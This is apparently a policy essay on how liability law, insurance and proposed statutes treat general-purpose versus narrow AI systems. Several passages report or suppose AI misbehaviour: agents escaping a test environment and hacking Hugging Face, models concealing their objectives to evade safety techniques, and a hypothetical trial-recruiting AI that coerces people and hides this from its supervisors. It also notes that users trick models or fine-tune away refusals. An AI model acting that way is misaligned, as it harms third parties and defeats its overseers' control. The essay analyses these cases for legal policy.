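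The difference between a model that refuses to answer and one that lacks the knowledge to answer matters most when someone gets around the restrictions. A user may trick the model into answering, and anyone with a copy of its weights may be able to fine-tune the refusals away. Adding knowledge the model never had is harder, although a determined person can do it. If breadth is dangerous because of what a model can do, liability that only leads developers to add refusals removes just part of the danger.

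### Insurers exclude generative AI, not breadth

Until recently, ordinary business insurance often covered losses involving AI because the policies didn't exclude them. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers are now ending it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms most general liability insurers build on, introduced an optional exclusion for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI.

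The exclusion spread quickly. By August, insurers had 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). No state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered replacement coverage. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services.

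The standard exclusion does not depend on how many uses a system has. It defines generative AI as a model trained on data that can create "content or responses," such as text, images or code. A chatbot that discusses only children's medicine doses meets that definition, as does a general assistant. A narrow program that reads X-rays might fall outside it, though an insurer could argue that an output of "fracture" is a response.

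These exclusions probably hurt small firms most. Anthropic could easily pay a $10 million claim itself, but the pharmacy startup with $50,000 in the bank could not. Some hospitals and pharmacies may refuse to buy from an uninsured startup and use a rich developer's general assistant instead. Insurance would then favor general-purpose developers because they are wealthy, even though insurers had never considered how broad the systems were. But a patient who cannot collect from the startup has more reason to sue the developer.

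Insurers could discourage breadth by charging more for each extra use, but they would have to charge more than their expected payouts, because they pay only what their customers owe. In the earlier example, a narrow company owes an average of $6 million a year for one use and a general-purpose developer owes $2 million for the same use. If insurers charged each company exactly what they expected to pay out, the developer would keep its $4 million advantage. The advantage would disappear only if insurers also charged the developer at least $4 million more per use for uncertainty, or for the chance that many uses might fail at once.

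Insurers seem unlikely to price each added use precisely for now. Lyons says they have little loss history, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market that is split on coverage and has no clear standard. An insurer that cannot estimate the cost of one more use will find it easier to exclude the whole technology. Insurance quotes for the same assistant with and without medical answers would be better evidence.

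The losses that worry insurers can also come from narrow systems. Lyons gives the example of an AI system that inspects goods on a production line and, if miscalibrated, may pass an entire defective batch, leading to thousands of identical claims. A nuclear power plant also has only one use, but a meltdown could cost more than insurers can pay. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues note in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for nuclear accidents at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could also exceed what insurers can pay. In each case, insurers care about how large the loss could be and how many claims would arrive together.

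### Is a broader model more dangerous?

A fair comparison is between one model with 400 uses and 400 narrow models that together offer the same uses. If each use causes the same harm in both cases, breadth adds nothing to the total harm. There are three main reasons to think breadth would add to it.

A broad model can combine skills that would otherwise be in separate products. Twenty skills make 190 pairs, and most are harmless, but a few are not. A model that can research a person's family, write a convincing message and imitate a relative's voice can run a scam from start to finish. A criminal could run the same scam with three narrow tools, but it would take more work. Breadth also makes testing harder, because checking all 20 skills separately leaves the pairs untested.

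Broad models also have abilities that nobody would have built as separate products. A witness before Canada's Parliament, quoted by openparliament.ca, said that a model that can help discover drugs may also help someone develop dangerous biological compounds, and that the same system can be used for hacking. The witness thought this would make liability rules for individual sectors hard to apply.

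The third reason is shared flaws. Suppose each of the 400 uses has a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, four will fail, whether they belong to one model or to 400. If the narrow models fail independently, the chance that 20 or more fail in the same year is very small. If the general-purpose model's uses all fail because of the same flaw, there is a 1 percent chance that all 400 fail together. The general-purpose model is then much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even though the average harm is the same.

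Some of the evidence that people cite for the danger of breadth is about ability. Kierans and colleagues argue that general-purpose models can be dangerous because of their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use. The EU's AI Act lets regulators consider how many tasks a model can do when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, but it presumes that risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations in training, which is a measure of scale. Anthropic warns investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. This problem also comes from ability, since a broad but weak model would not have it.

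Narrow tools can be very dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with their company's AI for designing drug molecules, which normally avoided toxic ones. When they set it to look for toxic molecules instead, it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made any of them, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one, but this single-purpose program had produced designs that few people would want a general chatbot to produce.

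That program also could not assess why someone wanted a molecule. A general-purpose model can detect a suspicious purpose in a request and refuse it. OpenAI says ChatGPT did this repeatedly with the Tumbler Ridge killer, who still carried out the attack.

The case that breadth adds risk is strongest for capable agents, because they can use several skills in a row without human help. The advocacy groups allege that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company, which the agents could not have done if they had only been able to write code or only been able to browse the internet. The case is much weaker for an assistant that adds recipes and travel plans. Whether a liability shield increases risk therefore depends on which uses it encourages developers to add.

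### How to detect a liability effect

Most signs so far suggest that liability is not rewarding breadth. Refusals, age checks and the loss of teenage users all reduce what developers sell. If a liability shield were rewarding breadth, companies should instead be moving risky uses from narrow products into general ones, where they would expect to pay less for the same injuries.

Researchers could test whether liability drives breadth by adapting the study of medical implants, which compared companies that served the same patients but had different access to suppliers. A similar study of AI would need a court decision that raised liability for narrow medical products but not for general assistants. Suppose Ohio's highest court made such a ruling, and companies then withdrew narrow medical products from Ohio while developers expanded their assistants' medical features there. If neither change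 happened in Indiana or Michigan, liability would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to check that Ohio had not changed its medical regulations at the same time, since that could have the same effect.

Even that result would show only what developers allow their models to do. Companies generally train the same model for all states, so a ruling in Ohio would probably not change the training data. To learn whether liability affects a model's underlying breadth, researchers would need a national change in the law and a comparison with developers that sell mainly in other countries.

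A company's own records could show whether liability or commerce led it to build a broader system. The most direct evidence of a liability motive would be a memo recommending that the company drop a planned medical app and put the same feature in its general assistant because injured users would find it harder to sue over the assistant. But if a lawyer wrote the memo as legal advice, attorney-client privilege would usually keep it out of court.

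## Proposals to stop the law from favouring breadth

In the earlier example with $10 million of harm from one use, a narrow company paid $6 million and a general-purpose developer paid $2 million. A reform that made each of them pay $2 million more would help victims, but the developer would keep its advantage. To weaken the incentive to build broader systems, a reform has to raise the general-purpose developer's share by more than the narrow company's. The developer's response also matters, because its cheapest way to reduce a larger bill may be to stop giving useful answers.

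Few of the proposals are about breadth. Supporters of the proposals mostly want to compensate victims or prevent catastrophes, and any effect on how broad AI models become is a by-product.

### Letting juries infer carelessness

In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upstairs window and hit a man in the street. He could not say what the dealer's workers had done wrong, but the court held that he did not need to, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

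Ramakrishnan would apply similar reasoning to AI. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find its developer careless without expert evidence on how the developer trained or tested it. Many states already have a rule like this for products that plainly malfunction. He suggests two ways to define a malfunction: the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or it violated a clear expectation of safety. A bolder court could require the developer to prove it was careful.

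A tenfold overdose violates any sensible expectation of safety, so the family in the father's story could reach a jury with little more than the chat log and the medical records. In the earlier example, a $300,000 claim with an even chance of success was not worth bringing because expert witnesses would cost $200,000. If the rule cut that cost to $30,000, the claim would be worth $120,000 on average after expenses. The same rule would apply to the maker of a dosing calculator, but a family suing that maker could already point to standard medical practice, so the rule probably raises the general-purpose developer's share more. The rule also helps when the use is unusual, since a chatbot that invents a toddler's dose of a dog's painkiller has plainly malfunctioned, even if few people ever ask for one. The developer could still argue that it owed no duty or that the injury fell outside the scope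 of liability.

Breadth could still help a developer under the test based on expectations. Everyone knows what a dosing calculator is supposed to do, but a company whose chatbot warns users that it makes mistakes can argue that nobody should have expected a reliable dose. The test based on crimes and intentional torts avoids this argument, but courts would need both tests because an overdose caused by an honest mistake is neither a crime nor an intentional tort.

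The rule should suppress little useful activity. It would not cover a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong or a programming lesson that a thief used, and a careful developer could still defend itself.

One objection is that victims who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate it, and such investigations can expose dangerous practices. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unfair to make people with strong claims pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. He says they have a reason to investigate anyway, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. He also doubts that victims can easily find independent experts, since many of the people who understand the leading models used to work for the companies that make them and may still own shares.

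### A duty to prevent fraud by AI agents

Making carelessness easier to prove does not help a victim to whom the developer owed no duty. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to keep her online business profitable, and it defrauds a supplier. The supplier's loss is financial, and in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants pay a lender misled by their careless audit, because they owed the lender no duty to prevent purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the market. The trader clearly owes no duty to people who act on the parrot's tips. Ramakrishnan objects that current doctrine treats the developer of a fraudulent agent like the parrot's owner.

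A general duty to prevent financial loss would go too far, because it could cover a programming teacher whose student later commits fraud. A general duty to prevent emotional distress might let users sue when a company retires a model they love, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty, which would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it.

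He points out that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and that a developer makes its agent, whereas an employer only hires its staff. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let the victims of an employee's fraud sue the investment bank that employed him. The court allowed this, although their losses were financial, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Developers have already seen models deceive people in tests, so they would find it hard to argue that fraud by an agent was unforeseeable.

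This duty would probably raise general-purpose developers' share of the harm more than narrow companies', because general agents can do more of the jobs where the likely injury is financial or emotional. It would also cover a store's security agent that locked an innocent shopper inside, whereas Abungu's test for duty covers only personal injuries. Victims would still have to prove carelessness, so a developer that tested its agents thoroughly for dishonesty would have a defense. Ramakrishnan is less sure how far to extend the idea. He finds the case for liability compelling when a model publishes a user's secrets, but accepts that such liability could be a significant burden on developers.

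### Treating the model like an employee

Employers pay for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they hired and supervised them carefully. Some scholars would extend this rule, called vicarious liability, to developers when a model does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The supplier could then recover damages from the developer of the fraudulent agent without proving that the developer had been careless.

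Ramakrishnan accepts that this works fairly well for deliberate wrongs such as fraud, but it works badly for deciding whether a model was negligent. A court could compare a diagnostic program's error rate with that of careful doctors, at least until nearly all doctors use the program and it is being compared with itself. But he sees no sensible comparison for a general home assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. No human does that job, and it is unclear which other AI systems would be similar enough. The developer of the general assistant would therefore face a vaguer standard than the maker of the diagnostic program, and that could preserve the advantage the reform was meant to remove.

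He also worries about the incentives vicarious liability would create. Suppose a developer can prevent misuse of a model's hacking abilities in two ways that cost the same. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, which prevents $5 million of harm, or check users' identities before giving them access to a more permissive version, which prevents $8 million. Vicarious liability might favor the first option, because a model that refuses suspicious requests looks more careful than a permissive one. The developer would also generally escape vicarious liability by publishing the model's weights, since a model running on someone else's computer is no longer acting on behalf of the company that trained it.

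In 2025, a Rhode Island bill, S 358, combined strict liability with a similar comparison to human conduct. It would have made developers liable to injured people who were not using the model, if a human would have committed a tort by doing what the model did. It was meant for harm that neither the user nor a firm adapting the model had intended or could reasonably have foreseen. In the father's story, the child was not the user, and a pharmacist who recommended ten times the right dose would be negligent, so under the bill the chatbot company would probably have to pay even if it had been careful.

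Under the bill, liability would not have depended on whether the developer could have foreseen the injury, so developers could no longer have cited a system's many uses as an excuse. But the bill would have done little about deliberate misuse, and courts would have had trouble applying the human comparison to jobs no human does. The bill did not pass that year.

### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

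Ramakrishnan cites two scholars who would apply strict liability to AI more selectively. Renee Henson defended it in 2024 for catastrophic harms, including those caused by foundation models. Weil favors strict liability for advanced AI and, according to Ramakrishnan, has suggested that courts might apply a stricter standard to foundation models than to narrow ones. Such a standard would directly offset any advantage from breadth, though a very capable narrow model might then carry too little liability.

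One version would limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and exclude ordinary ones, such as sending emails quickly. Ramakrishnan objects that many capabilities fall in between. If carrying out a long cyberattack on a power company is abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether finding flaws in sophisticated code is too, or finding them in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the harm each capability might cause against the reasons for releasing it, which negligence law already does.

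He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers only uncommon ones, so it might stop applying as more companies built models with these capabilities. By then, publishing a model that finds security flaws might help defenders more than attackers, but strict liability, if it still applied, would discourage its release.

Legislators could avoid some of the difficulty of defining dangerous capabilities by basing strict liability on the type of injury instead. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged lawmakers at a hearing on September 30, 2026, to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. A court can more easily determine whether someone died than whether a capability was abnormally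 dangerous. For those injuries, the narrow company and the general-purpose developer in the opening example would both pay the full $10 million. But Ohm's rule would also cover a medical agent whose reasonable decision happened to injure a patient. The objection that strict liability suppresses useful activity is therefore stronger against his version than against one limited to pathogens and cyberattacks.

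Weil has a good reply to the general worry about innovation. A negligence rule requires developers only to follow established practices, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Making developers pay for all the harm they cause gives them a reason to look for better practices.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

No court can make a bankrupt company pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Weil would therefore make developers pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In one example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into joining, hides this from its supervisors, and recruits 100 people who each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm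 from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

This reform would, more directly than the others discussed here, charge developers for harm a model could have caused but didn't. If a narrow recruiting program injured the same 100 people but could not have caused a catastrophe, its maker would owe $10 million, while the developer of the more dangerous general system would owe $2.01 billion. A broad but weak model would not incur the extra charge, which makes sense if the danger comes from ability rather than breadth.

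The $2 billion award is the right deterrent only if every such system causes a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion for developers to face the full risk in advance, and hardly any developer could pay that. Weil acknowledges that the approach fails if such warnings are unlikely, and that precautions against small accidents may not prevent large ones.

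Courts would also have to change the law considerably. They usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the victims' losses would be constitutional. The clinical trial award would be 200 times the victims' losses. Jurors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, although Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less evidence, before anything has gone wrong. A harder problem is the enormous incentive developers would have to hide near misses, which are among the most useful evidence about AI risk.

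### California removes one excuse

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the hospital in Abungu's example nor the developer of its scheduling agent could use that defence for the agent's mistake.

The statute still lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's fault. It makes no exception for general-purpose models and sets no separate rule for foreseeable misuse. The chatbot company can still argue that it had no reason to expect anyone to ask about a dog's painkiller, and that argument depends on the product's breadth. The law will suppress very little useful activity, but it probably won't change the liability gap between broad and narrow products much.

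### Products liability in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply products liability to AI under federal law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the bill covers software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make decisions or help people make them. That includes both the chatbot and the dosing calculator, so neither company could argue that its software was a service rather than a product. Individuals and federal and state attorneys general could sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

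The bill would matter more to the pharmacy startup. A firm that deploys someone else's AI could ask a judge to drop it from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent. This would shift liability toward the developer, the opposite of what the component parts rule does. But the startup might not benefit if it had fine-tuned the model, because a longer summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product.

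Products liability also leaves out some of the dangers of general-purpose AI. Ramakrishnan points out that it applies to products that companies sell or distribute, so it would not cover an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests. It also directs jurors' attention to design, though training finds a model's weights by trial and error and the real fault may be that the company tested too little or that its staff missed signs of misuse. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the AI LEAD Act replaces the word "manufacturing" with language about how developers produce a system, which might help with faulty training but not with careless monitoring after release.

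Claims over foreseeable misuse would probably remain hard to win. Products liability grew out of protection for buyers, and some courts still judge a product by what its buyers expect. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer manufacturer partly because nobody had shown that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, a scam victim's claim against a chatbot's developer could fail because the chatbot worked as the scammer expected.

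Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a later Senate proposal that would go further. Developers could be liable for financial losses, damaged reputations and psychological anguish, which would close some of the liability gaps that protect general-purpose agents. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable," victims would not need to show that a safer one existed.

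That exception could reward breadth. Courts have traditionally reserved it for dangerous products with little social value. An app that only makes fake nude pictures of real people might qualify, but the developer of a general image model that can do the same thing would point to its other uses. Lawmakers could prevent this by telling courts to judge the harmful ability separately from the model's other uses.

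### The push for liability for AI agents

The September hearing was mostly about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Liu, Hawley said, "If you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that his planned bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

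Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes terms stricter than "reckless design" suggests: a developer would face civil and criminal liability for its agent's hacking if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ohm told senators that such laws can be hard to apply to AI because they often require proof of human intent.

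The bill has a good test for foreseeability, which is whether a developer should have known what its agent could do, rather than whether it should have expected an attack on a particular company. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face, so under this bill the dispute would be about OpenAI's safeguards. A developer could not defend a skilled hacking agent by listing the agent's other uses. The maker of an agent that could only schedule operations would face little risk of liability, so the bill would make it somewhat more expensive to combine hacking with other skills. It might also discourage developers from building agents that search for security flaws for defenders, although good safeguards would be a defense. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the father.

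Other lawmakers were working on broader rules. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their AI agents (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senators were also discussing a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Such a duty would help victims more if they could rely on it in their own lawsuits.

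These proposals face resistance. Roll Call reports that several Republicans at the hearing worried about falling behind China, and that President Trump preferred voluntary commitments, which he called "morally binding." An injured person could not sue over the breach of a commitment that is only morally binding.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. It treats software, including AI, as a product, even if customers use it only over the internet. Under these rules, the father's family would not have to prove that the chatbot company had been careless.

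A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the directive's preamble says includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as children's predictable behavior. Asking a chatbot about paracetamol is clearly a reasonably foreseeable use. A company therefore gains less by declining to state a medical purpose than it does under the EU's AI Act. But a court might still decide that an obscure use was not reasonably foreseeable, so broader systems could keep some of their advantage.

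The directive has no separate rule for general-purpose models. If the pharmacy startup builds a defective model into its assistant, the patient can sue the developer as the maker of a component, and a third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce what either company owes the patient. Courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, but under the directive the developer cannot avoid liability merely by showing that it took reasonable care.

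Developers still have some defenses. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, and it says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older version of the directive, the EU's highest court ruled that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company may argue that a wrong dose is also just information, and the maker of the dosing calculator could argue the same. The family would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the answer. In Europe, that dispute could matter more than how many uses the chatbot has.

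### Insurance and audits

Weil's proposal to require more insurance for more dangerous models would make developers pay for risk when they deploy a model, before anyone is hurt. It would also give insurers, which are likely to be more cautious than developers, a say in whether a model is safe enough. But premiums reflect only what a developer would legally owe, so an insurance mandate works best against the advantage developers get from being unable to pay what they owe. To do much more, the mandate would need to be combined with stricter liability.

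Coverage may also be unavailable, because insurers have been excluding generative AI from their policies. If a mandate took effect before insurers were willing to sell coverage, the pharmacy startup would have to close, while a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could set aside its own money to pay claims. Basing the required coverage on a model's dangerous capabilities would be fairer to the startup than setting one minimum for everyone.

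Ramakrishnan suggests several statutes that target a developer's incentive not to look for risks. One would increase damages if a developer injured someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the earlier example of an obscure use, testing cost the developer an average of $500,000 and not testing cost $400,000. If the developer had to pay double for flaws it never looked for, not testing would cost $800,000, so it would run the test. This would affect developers of general-purpose AI most, since they have the most uses that might go untested.

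He would also consider extra damages for developers that did not hire independent investigators. Their directors and executives might also have to pay personally after a catastrophe. Another option would penalize a developer if a safety precaution already used by a comparable developer might have prevented its catastrophe. This would give general-purpose developers a usable standard of care, but competitors might persuade a company not to be the first to adopt a precaution.

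### Approval before release

Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability statute would be enough for the most advanced models. In 2024, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026, he believed highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials needed legal power to check developers' work before anyone was hurt. Weil agrees that some regulation is necessary but would keep liability at the center, because regulators know less about the technology than developers do and are better at enforcing known precautions than at finding new ones.

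A bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, according to Reason (2025). Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. The approval requirement would not change how much of the harm a developer pays for, but it would add a cost that falls mostly on advanced models. Because many of these models are general, that cost could offset a liability advantage. The requirement would also delay useful products, including safe ones.

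In testimony to Canada's Parliament, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that a law requiring more oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to make specialized ones. He said that most uses in business, science and medicine need a system that is very good at one kind of question. Developers could turn a general model into one that knows only about its field, which he thought would be much less dangerous.

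Bengio's prediction is plausible for companies that are already close to choosing a narrow product. In the earlier cost example, one general-purpose model became cheaper than separate narrow models at twelve markets. That point would move to fourteen if extra oversight cost the developer a flat $200 million, and to twenty-one if it cost $40 million per market. A company planning to sell in fifty markets would build the general-purpose model in either case. Oversight whose cost grows with the number of uses therefore discourages breadth more than a single approval does, but it is also more likely to stop a developer from adding harmless uses such as recipes.

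The safety benefit of a specialized model depends on whether the company removes its knowledge of other fields or only trains it to refuse questions about them. Regulators who want the result Bengio described would have to test what the model can do when someone tries to get around its restrictions, and charge less for oversight only if it passes.

### Proposals to limit liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI in their work. PYMNTS reports that a developer would first have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model and its limits. The text on congress.wiki still allows state claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation and use outside professional work, so the chatbot company could not use the Act against the father.

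A reasonable argument for this is that a doctor who knows a system's weaknesses can check its answers, and may check more carefully if the developer won't pay for mistakes. But the developer would have less reason to make the system reliable. The Act might also tend to favor narrow professional tools, the opposite of what critics of liability limits would expect. A diagnostic program sold only to doctors would have immunity for nearly all of its uses, while a general chatbot would have it for a small fraction.

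The Act had not become law by early December 2026, as far as public records show. A broader attempt failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to PYMNTS, the moratorium covered state rules on AI liability, design and performance.

The proposals from a16z would do more to protect general-purpose developers. The firm wants the law to presume that users are liable for what they ask a model to produce, and to make each defendant pay only for its own share of the blame. Suppose jurors put 60 percent of the blame for a $5 million injury on the pharmacy startup and 40 percent on the model's developer. The developer would pay $2 million and the startup its last $50,000, leaving the patient almost $3 million short. If each company were liable for the whole amount, the developer would have to cover the rest. The firm argues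 that paying by share protects startups from huge judgments for harm they only partly caused. That is true when the startup is the one with money, but the rule protects the developer when the startup has none.

The firm also recommends that any statutory duty of care apply only where a developer could reasonably have anticipated the harm and meaningfully contributed to it. That would write the foreseeability defense into the statute. A developer whose system has thousands of uses could then argue that it could not reasonably have anticipated the one that injured someone, unless lawmakers specified that anticipating the general kind of harm was enough.

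Caps on damages would favour the companies able to cause the largest losses. With a $100 million cap, a dosing company that caused $20 million of harm would pay all of it, but a general-purpose developer whose model caused $2 billion would pay 5 percent. The Price-Anderson Act limits liability for nuclear accidents in a similar way and, in return, requires plant operators to carry insurance. Weil thinks this arrangement made more sense for nuclear plants, because regulators knew how to make them safe, and wants AI developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves.

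One a16z proposal would give legal protection to reports of model failures that developers promptly submit to a federal agency. It deserves support even from people who want stricter liability. If victims could still sue over the injury and find the evidence elsewhere, a developer would pay just as much for the harm it caused and would have one less reason to keep quiet about the failure.
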